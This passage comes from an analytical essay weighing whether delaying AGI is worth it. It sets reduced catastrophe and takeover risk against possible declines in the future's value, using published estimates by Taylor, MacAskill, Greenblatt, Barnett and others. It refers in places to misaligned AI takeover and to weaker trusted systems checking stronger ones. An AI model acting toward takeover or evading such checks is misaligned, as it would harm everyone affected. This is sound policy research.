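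A steady decline in values strengthens the case for reaching AGI quickly and then waiting. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by 5% a year before AGI, to 19% after the first year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe, p, then grows by 1.25% a year. Suppose also that once AGI exists, six months of work cut the risk from 20% to 15%, so p grows by about 12% a year. If the value of the future, v, falls by 2% a year, waiting reduces expected value by about 0.75% a year before AGI and raises it by about 10% a year just after (own calculations). If values are improving, the case for hurrying to AGI is weaker, because extra years before it would make the future better as well as somewhat safer.

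But values may fare badly during the pause. Bostrom notes that systems just short of AGI could spread the means to make bioweapons, degrade political debate and raise the stakes of competition between rival powers. That would raise both h and d just when safety work is most productive. He concludes that the pause should be short.

### Early months and late months

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses monthly time steps. Gan models the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and, in the AI Futures Project's scenario described earlier, carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

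Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use and part from each step to a stronger one. A pause stops the steps, but the existing model goes on being dangerous. The value of a month's pause at the very start is therefore:

- Safety research lowers the hazard still to come at a rate of 0.086 a month, so a full month removes 8.3% of it. At that rate the saving is 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119.
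- A month spent with the current model adds 0.002, since that model is still fairly weak.
- The net saving is 0.117.

That month would be worth having even if it lowered conditional value by about 11%, since e^(−0.117) is 0.89 (own calculation). This is a larger loss than the 8.1% in the earlier example, where influence moves from 80/20 to 70/30.

A pause reduces risk less if it comes later. Three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, when the model in use is already very dangerous and little risk lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. Gan finds that from month 15.9 a pause raises the risk, so pausing then would be a mistake even if values were stable. A fall in v of 2% a year would bring that date forward by only about a day (own calculation).

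This may not contradict Bostrom, who wants a late pause, because Gan counts months from the point when AI already automates software engineering, which may be close to where Bostrom's pause begins. Gan also finds that the best time to start a twelve-month pause moves from month zero to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive with better models and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful.

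The 11% depends on the 75% starting risk. If everything else in the scenario stayed the same but the full-speed risk were 20%, an early month would cover a fall of about 1.9%, and at 5% it would cover about 0.4% (own calculations). Those are still large for a single month, because in Gan's scenario safety research removes about 64% of the remaining risk in a year. The simple model has it removing 10%. Putting Gan's speed into the simple model, with a starting risk of 20%, gives the following (own calculations):

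| Yearly fall in conditional value | Best delay if risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls by 64% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years | 5.2 years |
| 1% | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| 2% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |

When values are stable, fast progress on safety shortens the optimal delay because the work is soon done. It also makes the optimal delay much less sensitive to value change. Declining values should therefore most worry people who expect safety research to be slow.

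Nobody has measured how fast safety improves. If it doesn't improve at all, slowing down can make things worse, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. Gan finds that in this case, limiting the computing power for AI research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making developers use older models for that research would raise it by 16.8. Such a delay could be worthwhile only if values improved.

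### The delays now on offer

Recent proposals are mostly much shorter than thirty years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could buy "a year or two" for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing, in Gan's summary. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. It takes pacing to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives, and it concentrates on reducing existential risk. Gan lists its four options, with the example figures:

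- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (70%) and for published safety research (25%);
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may run, set at 1% a month and judged by outside assessors.

The table gives the yearly fall in v above which each of these short delays would be a mistake, assuming a background risk of 0.1% a year (own calculations).

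| Starting risk and yearly fall in risk | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| 20%, falling by 64% | 14.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% |

For someone who starts at 20% risk and expects slow safety progress, Amodei's delay of a year or two would be a mistake only if values fell by more than 2% a year. The earlier measure based on V-Dem's democracy scores, with countries weighted by the size of their economies, has fallen by about 0.9% a year since 2000. That rate would have to more than double, and the whole decline would have to last. For someone who starts at 5% and also expects slow progress, a lasting decline of 0.9% a year would be enough to rule out even a one-year delay.

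Over a year or two, though, values are more likely to change in jumps than at a steady rate. In the earlier example, the United States held half of all influence over AI, and a decline in its politics lowered v from 0.86 to 0.81, a loss of 5.8%. A 40% chance of such a decline during a one-year delay gives the same expected loss as a certain fall of 2.3% (own calculation). If a delay pushes the arrival of AI past an election or a leadership contest, the outcome could therefore affect v more than the long-term trend does, and it could just as easily raise v as lower it.

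The largest jump in losses from value change could come when a country loses its lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival has worse values, a country that delays alone may lose almost no influence for several months and a great deal soon after. Suppose that influence would move from 80/20 to 50/50 once the rival caught up. The loss would be 24% (own calculation), and even eliminating a starting risk of 20% would not make up for it. A country acting alone should then stop waiting before its lead runs out, even if its safety researchers want more time.

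An agreement between the rivals would remove much of this problem, and the AI Futures Project's longer plan depends on one. Under that plan, the United States and China would accept a verified slowdown and spread development over "maybe a decade or so", as Axios reports. Its supporters argue that slowing down would also limit how much power AI concentrates in a few countries and companies and give governments time to respond, which would make d smaller and might make it negative.

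Some of the decline in values may also come from AI itself, for instance if better systems make it easier to watch and control people. A pause in AI progress would only postpone that part of the decline, so that part shouldn't count against the delay. If v is falling by 2% a year and half of the fall comes from AI progress, the relevant d is 1%, and the best delay in the slow-progress example is seven years instead of 1.4.

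If d stayed at 0.9% throughout the decade, a ten-year delay from a starting risk of 20% would still raise expected value by 4.8%. The best delay, about eight years, would raise it by 5.0%. From a starting risk of 5%, a ten-year delay would lower expected value by 6.5% (own calculations, with risk falling by 10% a year).

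## Published estimates of both sides

The yearly falls of 1% or 2% in the examples so far are illustrations, and the 0.9% rate comes from an index of democracy, which doesn't measure the value of the far future. Very few people have published estimates of their own. The fullest attempt to estimate conditional value for different arrival dates is the January 2026 note for Forethought by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill. For the other side of the comparison, several people in a 2025 online discussion said how much a year of delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile.

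### Three dates and four conditions

Taylor and MacAskill wanted to know when work on AI does the most good. They compared three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research and development:

- **The end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. AI then improves itself mainly through better software, so its abilities rise quickly. Few industries other than software have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreements exist.
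- **The end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Governments and companies have had about a decade to get used to AI.
- **The end of 2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. AI probably improves more slowly after it automates its own research than it would on the earlier dates.

For each date they assumed that AI does not take over, and estimated the chance of reaching a near-best future. They treated this as the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

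1. **No extreme concentration of power.** Within about a century, no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources.
2. **No other catastrophe.** No war or pandemic kills everyone, or leaves survivors who are less democratic or more parochial.
3. **Good-enough values.** Enough of the people with power hold values that would lead them to a near-best future if they reflected well.
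4. **No failure of reflection or bargaining.** People don't lock in their values too early, suppress important ideas that are true, or wreck through threats the trades that would give each group most of what it wants.

A world that meets all four conditions might still miss a near-best future. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how the probability of such a world reaching one varies with the date, so they set it to 1. The totals are therefore too high as estimates of v, but the ratios between dates are right if the true probability is constant. The model uses a threshold, so it gives no value to a pleasant but mediocre future.

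| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
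| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Factors multiplied again (own calculation) | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Five of the six published totals equal the product of their factors or come very close. The exception is Taylor's total for 2045, which is 0.14 in the note, although the four factors multiply to 0.157. A chance of 35% instead of 40% in the last row would produce 0.14, so Taylor may have revised one figure and not the other, but the note has no explanation for the difference. The decline after 2035 is 48% using the published total and 43% using the factors (own calculations).

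### Reasons behind the numbers

Taylor estimated how likely China and the United States each are to gain a decisive lead, one so large that rivals could no longer resist, and how likely a tiny group would then be to take over. Taylor's three estimates of the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power are similar, at 76%, 80% and 75%, but the source of the danger differs.

- In 2027, China has a 10% chance of a decisive lead and the United States 85%. A tiny group would seize power in about half of the Chinese cases and 22% of the American ones. That adds 5 points of risk from China and 18.7 from the United States.
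- In 2045, China's chance is 50% and America's 35%, and the risk in the American cases has fallen to 7%. That adds 25 points from China and 2.5 from the United States.

These inputs give 76% for 2027 and about 73% for 2045, close to Taylor's 75% (own calculations). In 2027 almost four fifths of the danger comes from an American coup, while in 2045 nine tenths comes from China. The American danger falls because on longer timelines AI improves more slowly and the world has more time to prepare. MacAskill's inputs follow the same pattern. He thinks the chance that any country gains a decisive lead falls from 90% to 75% to 60%, and the chance that the United States wins the race falls from 95% to 80% to 50%. He puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50% in China and 10% to 20% in the United States, depending on the year.

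Other catastrophes make little difference, although a later date leaves more time for them. Between 2027 and 2045, the factor for other catastrophes falls by about 0.12% a year for Taylor and 0.17% for MacAskill (own calculations), close to the background risk of 0.1% a year in the earlier examples.

The two totals differ mainly because Taylor and MacAskill disagree about the chance of good-enough values. For a 2027 arrival, Taylor puts it at 57% and MacAskill at 16%, partly because MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people who start out sympathetic to utilitarian ideas would qualify. Both estimates peak in 2035. Taylor thinks a 2027 arrival makes a hasty lock-in of slightly wrong values especially likely, and that very early and very late dates could leave power with about a hundred people, too many to count as extreme concentration but few enough to be dangerous. MacAskill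 similarly expects that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them have good values, and that this is a much bigger problem if China gets a decisive lead.

On reflection, Taylor thinks liberal democracy is most likely on the middle date, but worries that on long timelines AI could spread ideas that corrupt people's values. MacAskill is less confident about this factor than about any other. He expects good ideas to win more often in an open society, but thinks "meme wars" between persuasive AI systems could be so harsh that only a state that controls information would survive them. On that view, Chinese leadership could even be an advantage.

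According to the note, v falls on long timelines mainly because authoritarian governments gain influence. MacAskill's numbers fit that explanation well, since good-enough values account for 73% of the decline in his estimate of v between 2035 and 2045, measured in logarithms. In Taylor's numbers, failures of reflection and bargaining account for 57% of the decline, and good-enough values for only 30% (own calculations). Taylor therefore worries most about what persuasive AI will do to people's beliefs in the 2040s, a danger that would exist even if democracies kept their lead.

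### How much of this is value change

Two of the four factors, good-enough values and reflection, describe the values of the people who will shape the future and what they do with those values. Multiplying only these two gives a rough estimate of value change (own calculations).

| Change in the two value factors | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2035 | +25% | +47% |
| 2035 to 2045 | −38% | −32% |
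| 2027 to 2045 | −23% | −0.5% |

Whether a delay produces an expected loss or gain depends on when AI would otherwise arrive. A ten-year delay from 2035 means an expected loss of about a third, while an eight-year delay from 2027 means a large expected gain. By MacAskill's numbers, an eighteen-year delay from 2027 results in almost no loss, because the decline after 2035 roughly cancels the improvement before it.

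The other two factors, concentration of power and other catastrophes, change much less. Together they rise by 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill from 2027 to 2035, then fall by 7% and 9% from 2035 to 2045 (own calculations). These factors aren't fully separate from values, since a dictatorship of 20 people would also affect whose values prevail. Still, most of the change in v before and after 2035 comes from the factors that depend on values and reflection.

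### Whether to wait past 2035

The note has no figures for takeover risk, but Taylor and MacAskill expect it to be lower on longer timelines. More researchers and money would go into preventing takeover, and people would know more by the time AI automated its own research. AI would probably also improve more slowly, leaving time for weaker, trusted systems to check the stronger ones. They think the best counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe, because it learns a great deal about human values from human writing before further training. A later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

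If these estimates are right, delaying AI from 2027 to 2035 raises both the survival probability and the conditional value, so there is no tradeoff. After 2035, the survival probability still rises but the conditional value falls, and no delay can make up for a proportional loss of value larger than the starting risk. On the published totals, a delay from 2035 to 2045 could be worthwhile only if the takeover risk in 2035 were above 48% using Taylor's estimates or 37% using MacAskill's. Correcting Taylor's total to 0.157 lowers the first threshold to 43%.

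Those limits assume that the extra ten years would remove all the risk. The table shows how low the risk would have to fall by 2045 if some remained (own calculations).

| Takeover risk in 2035 | Taylor, published total | Taylor, factors multiplied again | MacAskill, published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 40% | impossible | impossible | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% | 21% |
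| 60% | 23% | 30% | 37% |

Taylor and MacAskill also measure value on a scale where the future after a takeover is worth zero. If it were worth 0.02 of the best achievable future, the limit would rise to 52% on either set of published totals (own calculation). MacAskill's limit moves more because he expects the future under human rule to be worth so little that 0.02 is a large fraction of its value.

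Taylor's published total works out to a fall of 6.4% a year over ten years, and MacAskill's to 4.5%. Those rates are five to seven times the 0.9% a year from V-Dem's economy-weighted democracy scores. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting even briefly beyond 2035 would raise expected value only if the risk then were above about 40% on Taylor's numbers or 31% on MacAskill's (own calculations).

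The estimates cover only three dates, so v could peak well before or after 2035. A smooth curve through the logarithms of the totals peaks in 2034 or 2035 for Taylor and in 2036 for MacAskill. If AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027 with a 20% risk, falling by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight years on Taylor's curve and nine and a half on MacAskill's. Raising the starting risk to 50% lengthens each delay by little more than a year, because v falls steeply after its peak (own calculations). In the earlier examples, where v fell at a constant rate, the best delay depended far more on the starting risk.

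### A late arrival is different from a delay

A government-imposed delay may not bring the benefits that Taylor and MacAskill expect if AI arrives late, because those benefits depend partly on why it arrives late.

Long timelines would probably come with a slow takeoff, the period between automated AI research and systems far beyond human ability. If each improvement in AI is harder or more expensive than expected, it takes longer to reach automated research, and progress afterwards is slower too. AI can speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software improves fastest and is likely to be automated first, so an early takeoff would probably come from better software alone, and a later one would depend more on factories.

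A pause doesn't make software improvements any harder. If governments stopped AI companies just short of automated research in 2027 and let them go on in 2035, the software might improve as quickly then as it would have in 2027, but China would have had eight years to catch up. On Taylor's inputs, if the risk of an American coup stayed at 22% while the two countries' chances of a decisive lead moved to their 2035 levels, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would fall from 76% to 73%, whereas Taylor's estimate for 2035 is 80%. If the two value factors also stayed at their 2027 levels, v would be 5% lower in 2035 than in 2027, whereas the original factors make it 31% higher (own calculations).

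A pause could also be better than the note's 2035 scenario. If the United States and China agreed to it and verified it, and neither gained on the other, China's chance of a decisive lead would stay at 10%. If eight years of preparation still cut the risk of an American coup to 10%, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would reach 86.5%. With the other factors at their 2035 levels, v would be 41% higher than in 2027 (own calculation). On Taylor's figures, then, an eight-year pause could produce anything from a 5% loss to a 41% gain, depending on whether it slows the takeoff and whether it also holds China back.

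That range affects the decision. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, an eight-year pause that lowered v by 5% would have to cut the risk to below 16% to be worthwhile. A pause that raised v by 41% would be worthwhile even if it raised the risk to 43% (own calculations).

### How far to trust the numbers

Taylor's "illegible guesses" cover three of the four factors. MacAskill's figures include decimals, but he also gives no calculation for the value and reflection factors.

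Both accept that their ranking of the dates could flip, and small changes reverse Taylor's. Adding five points to the 2027 figures for values and reflection and subtracting five from the 2035 figures changes the totals to 0.25 for 2027 and 0.23 for 2035 (own calculation). Five points is well within the expected error of a guess about whether the rulers of the next century will reflect properly.

The agreement between the two sets of estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same four factors and MacAskill credits Taylor with the argument about meme wars that he applies to reflection. Before the exercise, both had expected the longest timelines to be best, because a very early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds after considering that China is more likely to gain a decisive lead later. The note presents its main lesson as conceptual, which is that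 anyone comparing dates should consider the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead on longer timelines. The note gives some reasons. China may produce advanced chips at home, its companies may overtake Western ones, and it may be better at expanding industry quickly, which would matter if later progress depended on chip factories. But the note does not connect these reasons to the 10%, 30% and 50% chances that Taylor gives China, or to MacAskill's 5%, 20% and 50%.

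MacAskill's estimate depends more on this premise than Taylor's does. If China's position in 2045 were no stronger than in 2035, and only its rise explained the declines in concentration of power and good-enough values, MacAskill's total would fall by 5% between those dates instead of 37%. Taylor's would still fall by 28%, because the worry about reflection doesn't require a Chinese lead (own calculations). So anyone who thinks democracies will keep their lead can largely dismiss the decline in MacAskill's total after 2035, but not the decline in Taylor's.

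### Stated prices for a year of delay

People also reveal how bad they think a delay would be when they say how much risk reduction would justify it. Several did so in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post *Winning the power to lose* (2025). The post compares people who want to speed AI up to a dog that escapes its owner and runs onto a road. The dog has won, but whether it is better off depends on how dangerous the road is. KatjaGrace argues that because people on both sides want a good future, everyone wins or loses together, whichever side gets its way. Matthew Barnett replied that the two sides also disagree about values, such as how bad it is to delay medical advances that could save people who are old now.

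Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that, all things considered, he would accept a year of delay to reduce existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. If the only downside of delay were the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from AI, he would accept it for a reduction of 0.002 points. About 0.7% of the population dies each year, so he weighs a 1% chance of existential catastrophe about 350 times as heavily as the deaths of 1% of the population.

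Most of the 0.1 points therefore covers something other than deaths. Greenblatt was considering a world where the US government is already taking strong action against AI risk, which delays AI by many years. An outside shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, could then put AI in the hands of worse decision-makers. He put the chance of such a shock at around 1% a year, with "some substantial chance" that it would greatly increase the risk from AI. He didn't show how he got 0.1 from this, but a shock that raised AI risk by ten points on average would give that figure (own calculation).

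Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, at first thought Greenblatt's figure was far too high. He doubted that any government facing the choice directly would accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01%. Greenblatt answered that governments accept large nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. He added that people may judge adding 0.1 percentage points of risk to get AI a year sooner differently from delaying it a year to remove the same risk. Habryka agreed that the figure made sense after Greenblatt explained that it included outside shocks.

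Logan Riggs, another commenter, started from the roughly 1% of people who die each year and concluded that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of doom by at least one percentage point. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that this gives no weight to people not yet born. Riggs agreed and said that including them would drastically lower the risk reduction needed to justify a delay.

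### What those prices imply for conditional value

The break-even formula converts the smallest risk reduction for which someone would accept a year's delay into the yearly value loss it implies. If that reduction is x percentage points and the survival probability without the delay is p0, the implied loss is x/(p0 + x) of the future's expected value. At a survival probability of 80%, Greenblatt's 0.1 points implies a loss of 0.001/0.801, or 0.12%. The table applies the formula to each published figure (own calculations).

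| Who named the price | Risk reduction wanted for a year's delay | Implied yearly loss if survival is 80% | If survival is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, deaths only | 0.002 points | 0.0025% | 0.004% |
| Habryka, for society | 0.01 points | 0.012% | 0.02% |
| Greenblatt, with outside shocks | 0.1 points | 0.12% | 0.2% |
| Riggs, people alive now | 1 point | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The bottom row measures lives lost among people alive now, so it is not an estimate of v. It resembles the rates in earlier examples only by coincidence.

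Greenblatt's 0.12% is also not a pure estimate of value change. A shock that leads to worse governance could make a takeover more likely, which would lower p, or it could leave survivors with worse values, which would lower v. Greenblatt describes it mainly as a danger to p. He doesn't mention the slow kind of change that opinion polls and democracy indices pick up. Adding it could raise his price considerably:

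- If values decline by 0.9% a year and the change lasts, a year of delay has to buy about 0.7 points of risk reduction at 80% survival, seven times his figure.
- At the rates implied by the published totals for 2035 to 2045, it has to buy about four points for MacAskill and more than five for Taylor.
- Between 2027 and 2035 the price is negative, since v rises with each year of waiting on both sets of estimates.
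- If outside shocks would also move influence from 80/20 to 50/50, as in the earlier example of a rival catching up, the 24% loss at 1% a year adds 0.24%. His price would then be about 0.3 points (all own calculations).

### How much a pause could buy

Greenblatt thinks the benefit of a pause could far exceed any of these estimated losses. He said that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less could easily halve existential risk, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. He also thinks that a two-year delay might cut the risk of a misaligned takeover by a half or perhaps a third if it came around the time when AI can do all safety-relevant work. During the delay, companies would stop raising their systems' general abilities but would keep using existing systems.

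The table shows how fast v could fall without cancelling those gains, for different starting risks (own calculations).

| Starting risk | Five years that halve it | Two years that halve it | Two years that cut it by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4% a year | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 7.8% | 18% | 13% |

At a starting risk of 20%, the five-year pause would still be worthwhile if v fell about 19 times as fast as Greenblatt's figure of 0.12% a year. He could have missed most of the loss from value change and still be right to want the pause. But this depends on his assumption that the pause halves the risk, which he said "feels about right". If the pause cut the risk only from 20% to 19%, it would be worthwhile only if v fell by no more than about 0.25% a year (own calculation).

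Barnett disputed this point. He put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at about 4%, and doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would lower it by more than a tiny amount. In his view, safety research depends on feedback from building systems and using them in the real world, and a pause would interrupt that feedback. Under Greenblatt's pause, companies could still deploy the systems they had, so some feedback would continue, but researchers couldn't learn from more capable ones.

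If the risk is 4%, as Barnett estimates, a five-year pause that removed all of it would offset a decline of only about 0.8% a year, slightly less than the 0.9% from the democracy scores. Barnett could therefore reject such a pause however well he thought it would work, provided he expected a lasting decline at the 0.9% rate. At Greenblatt's estimated loss of 0.1 points, though, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed just a fortieth of the 4% (own calculations). So if values are stable, the two disagree mostly about whether a pause helps at all, since even a small effect would be enough to favour it.

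Barnett wouldn't accept that figure, however, because he cares mainly about people alive now. He suspects ordinary moral opinion puts it closer to 1 point than to 0.1. He pointed out that society spends far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, that governments run up debts, and that birth rates are falling. Greenblatt replied that people also spend very little on research against ageing, and that they care more about children having full lives than about old people living longer. Barnett answered that much ordinary medical research is in effect research against ageing. Neither claimed that spending patterns settle the matter, and those patterns are weak evidence of how people would weigh a permanent change in who runs the world.

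Estimates of the starting risk in the discussion varied even more than estimates of the loss from value change. Riggs put the chance of doom at about 10%. Another commenter put the chance that people would lose control within five years of building superintelligence above 90%, and wanted a permanent halt. At 90%, a pause that removed most of the danger could justify losing more than four fifths of v, a larger fall than Taylor or MacAskill gives between any two of their dates.

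## Which assumptions decide the answer

Published estimates differ on the starting risk, how far a pause would lower it, and whether values would improve or worsen in the meantime. Only some of these disagreements change whether a delay is worthwhile. In the base case used here to identify them, a delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided (v) falls by 5%, and a future run by AI is worth nothing. Expected value is 0.8 without the delay and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 with it, a gain of 6.9%.

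The table changes one input at a time and shows where the gain disappears (own calculations).

| Input | Base case | The delay stops being worthwhile at |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in v | 5% | 11.1% |
| Risk after the delay | 10% | 15.8% |
| Value of a future run by AI, as a share of v | 0 | 55% |
| Starting risk, if the delay always halves it | 20% | 9.5% |
| Chance that something else kills everyone during the delay | 0 | 6.4% |

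The value loss can more than double before the delay is no longer worthwhile, and the delay needs to remove only 4.2 percentage points of risk instead of ten. A 6.4% chance of some other catastrophe over ten years is about 0.66% a year, more than six times the background risk in the earlier examples.

Published opinions fall on both sides of the 11.1%, 15.8% and 55% thresholds, even though these margins look comfortable. Taylor and MacAskill's numbers imply anything from a large gain in v to a loss of about half, depending on the dates. Greenblatt expects a well-timed pause to halve the risk, while Barnett expects it to do almost nothing. Barnett also sees no good evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth much less than a human one, while Soares expects it to be nearly worthless.

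### Low, middling and high starting risk

Which of these disputes matters most depends on the starting risk. The next table shows the gain or loss from a delay when one input varies over a moderate range and the others keep their earlier values (own calculations). The delay halves the risk except where noted.

| What varies | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.5% | +6.9% | +43% |
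| v falls by 10%, or not at all | −7.6% to +2.6% | +1.3% to +12.5% | +35% to +50% |
| The delay removes a quarter of the risk, or three quarters | −3.8% to −1.3% | +0.9% to +12.8% | +19% to +66% |
| A future run by AI is worth half of v, or nothing | −3.7% to −2.5% | +0.6% to +6.9% | +12% to +43% |

At a starting risk of 5%, value change matters about four times as much as the share of the risk that the delay removes. It is also the only input in the table that can change whether the delay is worthwhile, since even removing the whole risk would make up for only a 5% loss. At 50%, the share of the risk removed matters about three times as much as value change, but the delay is worthwhile in every cell. Someone who starts at 50% needs to know whether v could fall by a third, but doesn't need to estimate smaller losses.

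At 20%, safety and values matter about equally, and a one-point change in the final risk does roughly as much as a 1% change in v. No single row reverses the verdict, but any two pessimistic assumptions together do:

- If the delay removes only a quarter of the risk and v falls by 10%, expected value drops by 4.4%.
- If v falls by 10% and a future run by AI is worth half of v, it also drops by 4.4%.
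- If the delay removes only a quarter of the risk and a future run by AI is worth half of v, it drops by 1.9%, even with the original 5% loss of value (own calculations).

People with middling estimates of the risk have the most reason to study all the inputs, while those with very high or very low estimates can concentrate on one.

### When safety and values move together

Varying the inputs separately assumes that they are unrelated, but a delay may change them together. Suppose that a delay leads to one of two equally likely worlds. In one, governments cooperate well, so survival probability rises to 0.95 and the future is worth 1.1. In the other, they quarrel and waste the time, so survival probability falls to 0.75 and the future is worth 0.75. Multiplying the average survival probability (0.85) by the average value (0.925) gives 0.786, which is below the 0.80 expected without a delay.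 Multiplying the two numbers within each world and then averaging the results gives the correct expected value of 0.804, which is slightly above 0.80.

But nobody lives in the average world. The expected value is the average of 0.95 × 1.1 and 0.75 × 0.75, which is 0.804, so the delay is very slightly better than none. Multiplying the averages misses 0.0175, which is the covariance of p and v, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. In general:

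Expected value = average p × average v + covariance of p and v

The break-even formula needs the average value over the worlds that survive, which is 0.946 here, not the plain average of 0.925.

The opposite pattern is also possible. If v falls to 0.75 in the world where the survival probability is 0.95, and rises to 1.1 in the world where that probability is 0.75, the averages are the same but expected value is only 0.769. The delay then loses 3.9% (own calculations). Two people could therefore agree on the average effects on safety and values and still reasonably reach different verdicts.

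Competent governments would probably both run a pause well and look after their institutions, which makes p and v rise together. Strict enforcement can move them in opposite directions, because the delay that stops the most dangerous research may also involve the closest surveillance of people.

For example, suppose that a strict regime cuts the risk from 20% to 5% but lowers v by 20%, while a loose one cuts the risk only to 15% but lowers v by 2%. The strict regime lowers expected value by 5% and the loose one raises it by 4.1%. Someone who averaged the two would find that delay makes almost no difference (own calculations), so it is more useful to ask which delay governments would actually impose.

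### Whether a long ban leads to tyranny

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the main argument that safety and freedom would pull apart. It claims that a long worldwide pause would need enforcement powers that grow every year:

1. Any country that stayed outside, or cheated, could become enormously rich. Governments can't even close tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller.
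2. Training gets cheaper. Barnett estimated in 2023 that human-level AI might eventually need computation that then cost about $1 million. The price of computation halves every two to three years, so even a ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000% might lose its effect within a decade.
3. Better algorithms cut the computation needed even faster. One estimate, for computer vision, was a halving every nine months. Small experiments and published papers drive much of this progress, so stopping it would mean policing what people write and share.

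This reasoning leads him to warn about a global police state, though he calls the conclusion uncertain. Nora Belrose agrees in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which Belrose counts as an existential catastrophe. Belrose also thinks countries are very unlikely to agree to a worldwide pause. On this view, a ban would add little safety unless it were enforced, and enforcing it would be harmful.

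The break-even formula gives the probability of tyranny that would cancel a ban's benefit. If a ban cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% and has no other effect on values, an 11% chance of a permanent tyranny worth nothing is enough. If the tyranny is worth 30% as much as a free future, it takes a 16% chance. Barnett put the risk of AI-caused extinction at about 4%. At that estimate, even a ban that removed all the risk would be worthwhile only if the chance of this second kind of tyranny was below 5.7% (own calculations). This limit depends as much on his low estimate of AI risk as on his fear of a police state. He accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

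A commenter on Barnett's essay called global totalitarianism "extremely unlikely", because people and governments would sooner give up the pause than accept it. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that states have grown more powerful for two centuries. If the commenter is right, the expected harm to values is smaller, but so is the expected gain in safety, because a pause that people abandon when it becomes oppressive may end before the safety work is finished.

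Another commenter argued that a moratorium need not stop everything. The ban on nuclear tests still allowed laboratory work, and a ban on dangerous AI could allow any system that experts found safe. The commenter thought it would be foolhardy to refuse to build a "stop button" because we might not need it. Barnett said he would accept rules that prevented only dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them. The two disagreed partly about what "pause" means, since Barnett said a moratorium normally means not building the technology until the moratorium ends.

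A more substantial question is how long a pause could last without intrusive policing. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports building the ability to slow AI down. He notes that advanced chips come from a handful of companies and that large data centres are hard to hide. A large coalition of countries could therefore be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a system able to end the world.

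Algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. He thinks algorithmic progress would slow during a pause, though AI that does its own research could speed it up again. He says the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project would be much scarier than chip inspections.

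Carlsmith and Barnett agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Pausing for a few years would require inspectors in data centres, while pausing for several decades would require someone to monitor researchers. Barnett says he is quite uncertain whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

### Three forms of delay

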